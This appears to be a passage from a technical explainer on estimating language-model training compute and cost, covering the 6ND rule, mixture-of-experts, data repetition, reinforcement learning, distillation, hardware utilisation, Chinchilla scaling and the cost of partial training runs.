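In a dense model, N determines the compute per token and is a reasonable guide to how much the model can learn. In a mixture-of-experts model, active parameters determine the compute per token, but neither the active nor the total count predicts how much the model can learn on its own. The sparse model that Tian and colleagues tested performed like a dense model with seven times its active parameters, or about a third of its total. They also cite DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 2.8 billion active parameters out of 16 billion, which performed like a dense model with 7 billion. That is two and a half times its active parameters, so no fixed factor converts active parameters into the size of an equivalent dense model.

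The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which looks almost exactly compute-optimal, but on 400 per active parameter. Neither figure is quite comparable to the Chinchilla ratio, which comes from dense models. If a model this sparse needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, the best ratio would be about 120, and DeepSeek used roughly three times that many tokens. This estimate is rough, but more informative than either simple ratio.

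Dense and sparse models with the same loss can perform differently on some tasks. Abnar and colleagues compared such models and found that sparsity made little difference on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but denser models did better on reading comprehension, possibly because they do more computation per token.

Sparsity can also hurt small models. Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters instead of letting it grow, and found that for totals up to about 500 million, dense models were best at most budgets. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* likewise reports that the best share of active parameters falls as the total grows. The share that suits a large sparse model may therefore be too low for a small one, so a researcher who shrinks the large model for an experiment has to choose what to keep constant.

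### Parameters used more than once

Parameter sharing also breaks the dense-model assumption, but it makes the 6ND estimate too low instead of too high. If a model passes each token through the same stack of layers four times, each parameter is used in 24 operations per token instead of six, so 6ND with the published parameter count gives a quarter of the true compute. Abnar and colleagues call this negative sparsity and leave it for future work. Epoch AI's general rule covers both cases because it counts connections in the network. A parameter used four times per token counts as four connections, and one in an idle expert counts as none.

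DeepSeek-V3 shares a small fraction of its parameters between the main model and an extra module, which predicts the token after the next one during training. Both use the same output table, so each of the table's 0.9 billion parameters is used twice per token. The module also has its own layer and matrix, which the published parameter counts leave out. In total, the module adds about 4% to the compute. Including the 14% for attention over the context, DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 from the simple formula.

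## One pass over the data, repeated data and reinforcement learning

The D in C ≈ 6ND is the number of tokens processed in training, but people who estimate training compute often use the dataset's size instead. The two are equal only if the model trains for exactly one epoch, meaning one complete pass over the data, so this substitution relies on the one-epoch assumption.

The matrix products for a token are the same whether or not the model has seen it before. If a dataset has U unique tokens and the model makes k passes over it, D is kU and the estimate becomes:

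C ≈ 6NkU

Epoch AI multiplies by the number of epochs in its database for this reason. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters makes four passes over 5 billion tokens:

6 × 10^9 × 4 × (5 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Counting each token in the dataset only once would give 3 × 10^19 FLOP, a quarter of the correct figure. One pass over a dataset of 20 billion tokens would take the same compute as the four passes but would probably produce a better model, because a model learns less from repeated text.

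### Why one epoch was normal

Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a fresh one and usually improves the model less, so developers had little reason to repeat text while fresh text was plentiful. Min (2026) suggests in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that researchers treated data as unlimited in the early scaling laws because nobody yet had enough compute to use up the text on the web.

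Compute has since grown much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about 3% a year in web text and fourfold a year in the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on text. Compute-optimal training increases model size and data by about the same factor, so four times the compute calls for about twice the tokens. After five years at these rates, developers would want about 32 times as many tokens, but the stock of text would have grown by only about 16%.

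Quality filtering reduces the supply of data further. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now discard much of the raw text and deliberately repeat the best of what remains. In fields such as mathematics and code, the available data can be orders of magnitude smaller than the amount a developer has the compute to train on.

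### What a repeated token is worth

The best-known study of repetition is from 2023, by Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, and varied both the compute budget and the number of repeats. At a fixed budget, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as fresh data. After that, each repeat was worth less. They summarised the results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

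effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/R*))]

The constant R* controls how quickly repeated tokens become less useful, and its fitted value is about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, so the model in the example above would do about as well as one trained on 18.6 billion fresh tokens, but would take as much compute to train as one trained on 20 billion. Forty epochs are worth about 15, and no number of epochs is worth more than about 16.

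*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the second pass is worth a fraction δ of the first, the third δ², and so on. The total cannot exceed U/(1 − δ). Under either formula, extra epochs eventually stop helping but never raise the loss. In the 2026 paper's experiments, though, the loss began to rise after too many repeats. Kim and colleagues saw the same when training a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. They also point out that the 2023 study excluded from its fit most of the runs in which the loss rose.

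The loss rises because the model overfits. It learns accidental details of its training text, which makes its predictions for other text worse. Larger models overfit sooner. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens as fresh ones and add a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is a constant times (k − 1) × N/U, where k − 1 is the number of extra epochs and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token.

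They tested a more detailed version of this formula by asking which model each scaling law would recommend for a given amount of data and compute, and then training all the recommended models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

| Scaling law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
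| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The three runs have nearly the same value of 6NkU, but their perplexities differ greatly. When data is scarce, an estimate of training compute is a poor guide to model quality unless the number of epochs is also given.

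Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more directly. For each run with repeats, they found how many fresh tokens the same model would need to reach the same loss in one epoch, and divided the gain by the number of repeated tokens. A token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeat fell to half a fresh token after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300.

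Training for four epochs did more harm in these measurements than in the 2023 formula. By that formula, the average repeated token is worth about 0.9 of a fresh one at four epochs. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the value at four epochs fell from 0.81 for a model with 59 million parameters to 0.59 for a model with a billion parameters.

The effect on the loss is still small. Chai and Xiong's fitted formula implies that the example model would end about 0.012 bits per byte worse than with fresh data, or roughly 0.03 in loss per token. This extrapolates from models with at most 361 million parameters. But 0.03 is about two thirds of the gap between AdamW and Muon in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so repeating data in only one of two runs could easily distort a comparison between training methods.

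On a fixed set of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it barely changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model. A small experiment meant to predict how a large model will handle repetition should therefore reduce the amount of unique text in proportion to the model's size.

The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong compared runs with the same model size, unique tokens and epochs, and therefore the same compute. They found that going through one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, about 40 times the penalty in the example.

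### Using more compute on the same text

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout. Other groups have adjusted theirs for repeated data and found that far more epochs can be useful.

Kim and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and put no limit on compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They corrected this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so discourages overfitting. For the larger models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and with it the loss kept falling as models grew.

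They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (ensembling). They estimated that a single model could approach a loss of 3.43 as its size increased without limit, while an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models could approach 3.27 as the number of models increased without limit. They also estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the limit for increasing both model size and ensemble size. One explanation, proposed in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), is that extra epochs keep fitting the data but also amplify noise specific to one model or training order, and averaging delays the point at which this noise outweighs the benefit of further fitting.

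These gains take a lot of compute. One pass of a 300-million-parameter model over 200 million tokens takes 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Training eight such models for 16 epochs each, the number of epochs that works best for a single model of that size, takes 128 times as much.

Min found that batch size also matters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a billion unique tokens in batches of 512 sequences, reached its lowest loss of 3.124 after 8 epochs. With batches of 64, the loss kept falling until epoch 20 and reached 2.977, probably because the noisier gradients of small batches limit overfitting. Reshuffling documents into new sequences every epoch and changing how the model stores and regularises its embeddings let the loss keep falling until epoch 32, when it reached 2.946. Going from 8 to 32 epochs raised compute from 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP to about 2.9 × 10^20.

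Small batches are hard to use at scale because the updates have to happen one after another. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion unique tokens, could need more than 20 years to get close to its best loss.

Some methods also change the figure of six operations per parameter. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict each text twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with random tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. But the model processes every sequence twice, so the compute is close to 12ND if D counts only the original tokens.

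Repeating data can even work better than using new data in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for the same number of updates, several passes over a few long worked solutions can be better than one pass over many.

All of these pretraining experiments were far below frontier scale. The largest, the 2023 study, went up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The studies consistently suggest that training for two epochs does little harm, but the evidence for 20 or 30 epochs comes from Min's much smaller runs, on a billion unique tokens, and may not apply to large runs.

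### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to pass over. The model attempts a problem, such as a programming task, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes the tokens in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely.

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations, while learning from it takes the usual 6N. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts 8N for each token that the model both generates and learns from. At each of the 50 steps in one of its runs, a model with about 7 billion parameters made eight attempts at each of 128 problems, averaging 4,200 tokens per attempt. The whole run took 215 million tokens and 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

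The model often learns from only some of the tokens it generates. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If every attempt gets the same score, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, and the program can discard all the attempts.

If the model generates G tokens and learns from L of them, the total is 2NG + 6NL. Dividing by L, and writing p for the share L/G, gives:

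operations per learned token = (2/p + 6) × N

| Share of tokens learned from | Operations per learned token | Share of compute spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8N | 25% |
| 50% | 10N | 40% |
| 25% | 14N | 57% |
| 10% | 26N | 77% |
| 4.3% | 52N | 89% |

The last row is a real training run from *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026), which used GRPO to train a model with 8.19 billion parameters on simulated customer-service tasks. The model processed 2.49 billion tokens while attempting the tasks and learned from 108 million. The run took 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Using 108 million as D in 6ND would give about a ninth of that total, and using 2.49 billion would give 2.7 times the total.

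Discarded groups explain only part of the low share, since between 8 and 20 of the 20 groups in each batch were kept. The count of generated tokens also includes text the model received as input, which is a lot for an agent in a long conversation. Generation probably took even more than 89% of the compute, because the run used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The backward pass can then skip the gradients of the original weights, so learning takes closer to 4N per token than 6N.

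Generating attempts used most of the compute, so Gill and colleagues ended attempts early. They trained a small network to predict from the first steps whether an attempt would succeed, and stopped the attempt once the prediction was confident enough. This cut total compute by up to 47% with little change in the model's success rate.

The share p can be very small on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and training uses only the successes, each token used for training takes about 206N operations. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) addresses problems that the starting model almost never solves. It gives the model the opening of a correct solution found by earlier sampling and has it complete the rest, which makes further use of the compute that went into finding the solution.

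Other models can add to the total. Some methods compare the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self to stop it drifting too far, which adds 2N for every token the copy reads. A separate model with M parameters that scores the attempts adds 2M per token. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) recommends that papers report compute for generation, learning and scoring separately, because runs with the same total can involve very different training.

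### Synthetic data and distillation

Another model can also write the training text. If a teacher with M active parameters generates the data and a student with N parameters trains on it once, they use 2M + 6N operations per token in total. Generation takes more compute than training if M is more than three times N. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49 billion active parameters) as the teacher and a student with 8 billion parameters, generation takes 98 billion operations per token and training takes 48 billion.

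If the developer keeps only a fraction a of the generated text, the teacher's compute per token the student processes rises to 2M/a. If the student trains on the text for k epochs, this falls to 2M/(ak), because the teacher generates the text only once. Repeating data is therefore more attractive when the data took a lot of compute to generate.

In distillation, a student model is trained to imitate a teacher, using either text the teacher has written or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Both require forward passes through the teacher. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Running the eight teachers takes 4.8 billion operations per token, compared with 1.8 billion for training the student, and the teachers had to be trained first.

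Estimates of a model's training compute usually leave out the compute a teacher model used to generate its training data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts synthetic data generation among a company's other research and development costs, separate from the final run. Another company's models may even do some of the generation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's models did the computation for those answers, so an estimate based on the size and training data of MiniMax's own models would not include it.

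### How large these phases are

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, took about 0.2% of the GPU time for DeepSeek-V3, according to DeepSeek's technical report. A little over a year later, *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-software company Cursor, described a model built by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model as its predecessor. Post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model, so applying 6ND to the pretraining data would miss more than half of the total.

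Small experiments also suggest that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Chess puzzles are easy to score and the model was tiny, so the specific percentages may not apply to large language models.

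Few developers publish such figures. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and argues that the method has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pretraining does, so its share of training compute is larger when measured in GPU time than in operations.

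## From operations to GPU-hours, dollars and model size

The price of a training run depends on how quickly its chips get through the operations. Denain and Wu convert operations into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak rate, in operations per second, comes from the GPU's data sheet. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of that peak used for operations the model requires. Multiplying the peak rate by MFU gives the useful rate a GPU sustains in practice, and multiplying that by 3,600 gives the useful operations it completes in an hour.

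One of the optimiser runs by Zhao and colleagues used 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 GPU made for China, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At an MFU of 35%, it would complete about 1.25 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so the run would take about 145 GPU-hours and cost about $290 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### Model FLOP utilisation

No large run gets close to 100% MFU. GPUs spend time waiting for data from their own memory and from other GPUs, and some of the operations they perform don't count. For example, the definition that Sarkar and colleagues use excludes the operations that recompute activations. If the GPUs run at 40% of their peak with full recomputation, the MFU is 30%.

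When a developer publishes no utilization figure, Epoch AI assumes 30–50% for large distributed runs. Denain and Wu use a lower range of 15–35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies, because the H800 has the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, their article gives 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. At the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, an operation in reinforcement learning costs about twice as much as one in pretraining using the main text's range, and about seven times as much using the appendix's.

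Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower MFU than dense ones because their GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that in a dense model, computation grows with the number of parameters, which keeps communication a small share of each step.

### DeepSeek-V3's hours and cost

The 6ND estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts pretraining at 2.664 million H800 hours, so the useful rate per GPU was:

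3.3 × 10^24 / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) = 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is 35% of the H800's peak. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost $5.328 million. Extending the context to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.576 million. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it is based on the assumed price, not DeepSeek's actual spending.

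An estimate based only on the number of operations would have been much less certain. With Denain and Wu's ranges of 15–35% for MFU and $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour, the formula gives a pretraining cost of about $4 million to $18 million.

DeepSeek later published its own measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which reports training on 272.8 billion tokens a day with 2,048 GPUs, at an MFU of 38.94%. At the same speed, 6ND again gives 35%. Most of the difference comes from attention over the context, which 6ND omits. The paper also gives an MFU of 43.73% when counting attention between every pair of tokens in the context, instead of only between each token and the ones before it.

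The choice of peak rate makes an even larger difference. GPUs multiply faster when they store numbers in fewer bits, and an H800's peak roughly doubles from the 16-bit format BF16 to the 8-bit format FP8. DeepSeek did most of its matrix products in FP8 but reports utilisation against the BF16 peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* used an FP8 peak. It also assumed DeepSeek had the slower PCIe version of the card, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the faster SXM version.

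| Operations counted | Peak rate (FLOP/s) | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 0.99 × 10^15 (BF16) | 35% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 0.99 × 10^15 (BF16) | 39% |
| With attention between all pairs | 0.99 × 10^15 (BF16) | 44% |
| 6ND | 1.5 × 10^15 (FP8, PCIe) | 23% |
| 6ND | 2.0 × 10^15 (FP8, SXM) | 17% |

All five rows describe the same chips running at the same speed. An MFU figure is therefore useful in the cost formula only if we also know the peak and the operation count used to calculate it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that in training with 4-bit numbers, utilisation measured against the BF16 peak can exceed 100%.

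A low MFU doesn't necessarily mean slow training either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% MFU for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, counting 6ND operations and using the BF16 peak. That peak is 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so each GPU sustained about 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, over a third more than DeepSeek's H800s did. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers have to work hard to keep utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters grow.

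MFU usually describes steady running, but the bill also covers interruptions. Sarkar and colleagues use a separate factor, goodput, for the share of time a cluster spends training rather than saving its progress, recovering from failures or waiting for data. In the Beam run, slow steps after restarts reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%, which adds about 17% to the GPU-hours. DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million GPU-hours is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 it gives per trillion tokens, so the total may have been calculated by multiplying that rate by the token count. If so, it leaves out any time lost to interruptions.

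### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

A budget in dollars fixes C but not N or D. The same 6 × 10^23 FLOP could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They analysed the results in three ways. One was to fit a formula for the loss:

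L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

The optimum follows from the constraint C = 6ND. With C fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The added parameters shrink the second term by about α percent, and the missing tokens increase the third by about β percent. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

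α × a/N^α = β × b/D^β

With D = C/(6N), the best N is proportional to C^(β/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, so parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute and their ratio stays the same.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempted replication of the 2022 study, reconstructed part of the data, refitted the formula and questioned the original's very narrow confidence intervals. The new fit has E = 1.817, a = 482, b = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP, it gives an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The original constants give 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter, far from the results of the 2022 study's other two methods.

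Those two methods, which didn't use the formula, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. In the first, the group trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time. In the second, it varied model size at nine fixed compute budgets and looked for the lowest loss at each. The resulting recommendations stay between 20 and 22 tokens per parameter for every size from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, which is why the rule is about 20.

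The group tested the prediction with Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and used roughly the same compute. The refitted formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

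For Gopher, 1% more tokens would have lowered the loss almost three times as much as 1% more parameters. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, works out to 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. A compute-optimal model a tenth the size also needs only a tenth of the tokens, so training it takes a hundredth of the compute. The Chinchilla study projects 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.23 × 10^22 for one with 10 billion, which is about a hundred times as much.

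### Why Kaplan and colleagues reached a different split

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended very large models trained on relatively little data. In their results, the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. When compute grows ten-thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 multiplies the model's size by about 830, while an exponent of 0.5 multiplies it by 100. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Gopher on 1.1.

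Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap to the learning-rate schedule used by Kaplan's group, but two studies from 2024 suggest that the schedule accounts for little of it. Developers normally lower the learning rate gradually over a run. Kaplan's group used one long schedule, set for about 130 billion tokens, regardless of the run's length. The explanation was reasonable, because losses measured partway through such a schedule are higher than a run planned to end at that point would reach.

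In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group left out embedding parameters, which make up a larger share of small models, and its own models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, when the count without embeddings grows a hundredfold, from 1 million to 100 million, the full count grows only about 21-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

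"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" tested how much counting embeddings matters by removing them from the counts in the Chinchilla loss formula and simulating training runs at the sizes Kaplan's group had used. The exponent relating optimal model size to compute rose from about 0.5 to 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, so the change in counting was enough to roughly reproduce Kaplan's 0.73. The paper also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

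Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one step at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and two datasets. The exponents after each step were:

| Correction, added to those above it | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's set-up) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
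| Count the operations of the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Counting the output layer closed 38% of the gap on one dataset and 48% on the other. This layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

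Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. Small models needed extra tokens to get past it, which made the best number of tokens seem to grow slowly with compute. Batches of half a million tokens were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, the change Hoffmann's group had thought important, moved the exponent by only 0.03.

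The two studies disagree on the share due to counting partly because they explain different exponents. Pearce and Song compare their result with Kaplan's 0.73, which includes a later correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues start near the unadjusted value of 0.88. Counting was the largest single cause in both studies. The 38–48% estimate is probably the better guide to how the original experiments went wrong, since it comes from changing one thing at a time in real runs at similar sizes.

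The error lasted until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took a series of expensive runs.

### Training beyond the optimal number of tokens

Developers now train most models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. It doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model takes less compute to run, both for customers and in reinforcement learning.

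The refitted loss formula shows how much extra training a smaller model needs. Each model in this table reaches the same predicted loss as the compute-optimal one in the first row:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 37 billion | 3.4 trillion | 93 | 1.3 | 1/2 |
| 24 billion | 8.4 trillion | 350 | 2.1 | 1/3 |
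| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 | 1/4 |

Halving the model from its optimal size adds only 26% to the training compute needed to reach the same loss, and the smaller model saves that much compute in use once it has generated about 2 trillion tokens. Each further reduction in size adds more training compute. A model smaller than about a seventh of the optimal size could never reach the same loss, however many tokens it was trained on, because the second term of the loss formula, which depends on model size, would be too large by itself.

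The lower rows are rough extrapolations, because no run behind the constants went beyond 500 billion tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that laws fitted at a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict less well at other ratios. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, in which the effects of N and D depend on each other. On one large set of runs, its error in extrapolating to more tokens was less than half that of the Chinchilla formula.

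EleutherAI advises developers to first decide how much running the model may cost, then choose the largest model within that limit and train it on as many tokens as possible. Published ratios of tokens to parameters suggest that many developers do something similar. The figures in this table for 2022 to 2025 come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and the rest are calculated from the model sizes and token counts that OpenAI and DeepSeek published.

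| Model | Year | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 554 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | about 2,800 |

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and that recent models were at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of the rise comes from the shift to mixture-of-experts models, which need more tokens per active parameter in any case. But Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, has one of the highest ratios in the table.

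Overtraining changes the coefficient in C = 120N² but not the exponent. At any fixed ratio r of tokens to parameters, compute is 6rN², so a model a tenth the size takes a hundredth of the compute. Developers often train a family of models on the same data instead, in which case compute is only proportional to model size. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens each, so the smaller one took about a tenth as much compute as the larger.

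## What a partial training run is and what it costs

A partial run saves compute through a smaller model, fewer tokens or both. If the full run has N parameters and D tokens, and the partial run has N′ parameters and D′ tokens, the sixes in 6ND cancel and the partial run takes this fraction of the compute:

f = (N′/N) × (D′/D)

Suppose a laboratory trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens. This takes 10^25 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. On H800 GPUs at 35% MFU, it would take about 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

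A researcher can test an idea with less compute by training the full-size model and stopping early, or by training a smaller model on fewer tokens. A third option, called a branch, is to start from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and continue briefly with one thing changed.

| Partial run | Parameters | Tokens | f | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size model, stopped early | 100 billion | 1.67 trillion | 10% | 10^24 | $1.6 million |
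| Model and data a tenth the size | 10 billion | 1.67 trillion | 1% | 10^23 | $160,000 |
| Model and data a hundredth the size | 1 billion | 167 billion | 0.01% | 10^21 | $1,600 |
| Branch from a full-size checkpoint | 100 billion | 50 billion | 0.3% | 3 × 10^22 | $48,000 |

The costs are calculated with the same MFU for every run. The branch's cost excludes the training that produced the checkpoint, because laboratories save checkpoints during large runs anyway.

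One experiment usually takes several runs. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the compute needed for a research result is proportional to the compute per example, the size of the dataset and the number of runs. The fraction f covers the first two, so an experiment with n equal runs takes n × f of the full run's compute. A comparison needs at least two runs, and tuning can need far more. *Green AI* cites a DeepMind project that tried 1,500 combinations of settings for one type of language model. With f at 0.01%, that many runs would take 15% of the full run's compute, or about $2.4 million.

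### Which questions each kind of run can answer

Stopping a full-size run early can answer questions that depend on the model's size and are settled early in training, such as whether the model fits in memory, how fast it trains, and whether the loss diverges at a given learning rate. Developers also use these short runs to choose settings. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Falcon's developers set the final learning rate by continuing whichever run was doing best after the warm-up.

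A smaller model can go through the whole training recipe, including the end. This makes it suitable for comparing architectures or optimisers, as in the tests of AdamW and Muon, and for fitting scaling laws. Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras tuned the main settings of their Celerity models at small scale, then used scaling rules to set them for models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. Applying such results to a much larger model assumes that what works best at small scale still works best at large scale.

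A branch can test a change that a developer would make late in training, most often to the data. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, researchers tested candidate datasets in "microanneals", branches of 5 to 10 billion tokens. They compared each result with a branch trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text, to separate the effect of the new data from the effect of training longer. They then tested promising datasets together in branches of 100 billion tokens. In the example above, a 10-billion-token branch would take 0.06% of the full run's compute, and a 100-billion-token branch would take 0.6%.

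The result can depend on the branch's length. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) therefore uses branches of six lengths, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, to estimate how a data source's value changes with compute.

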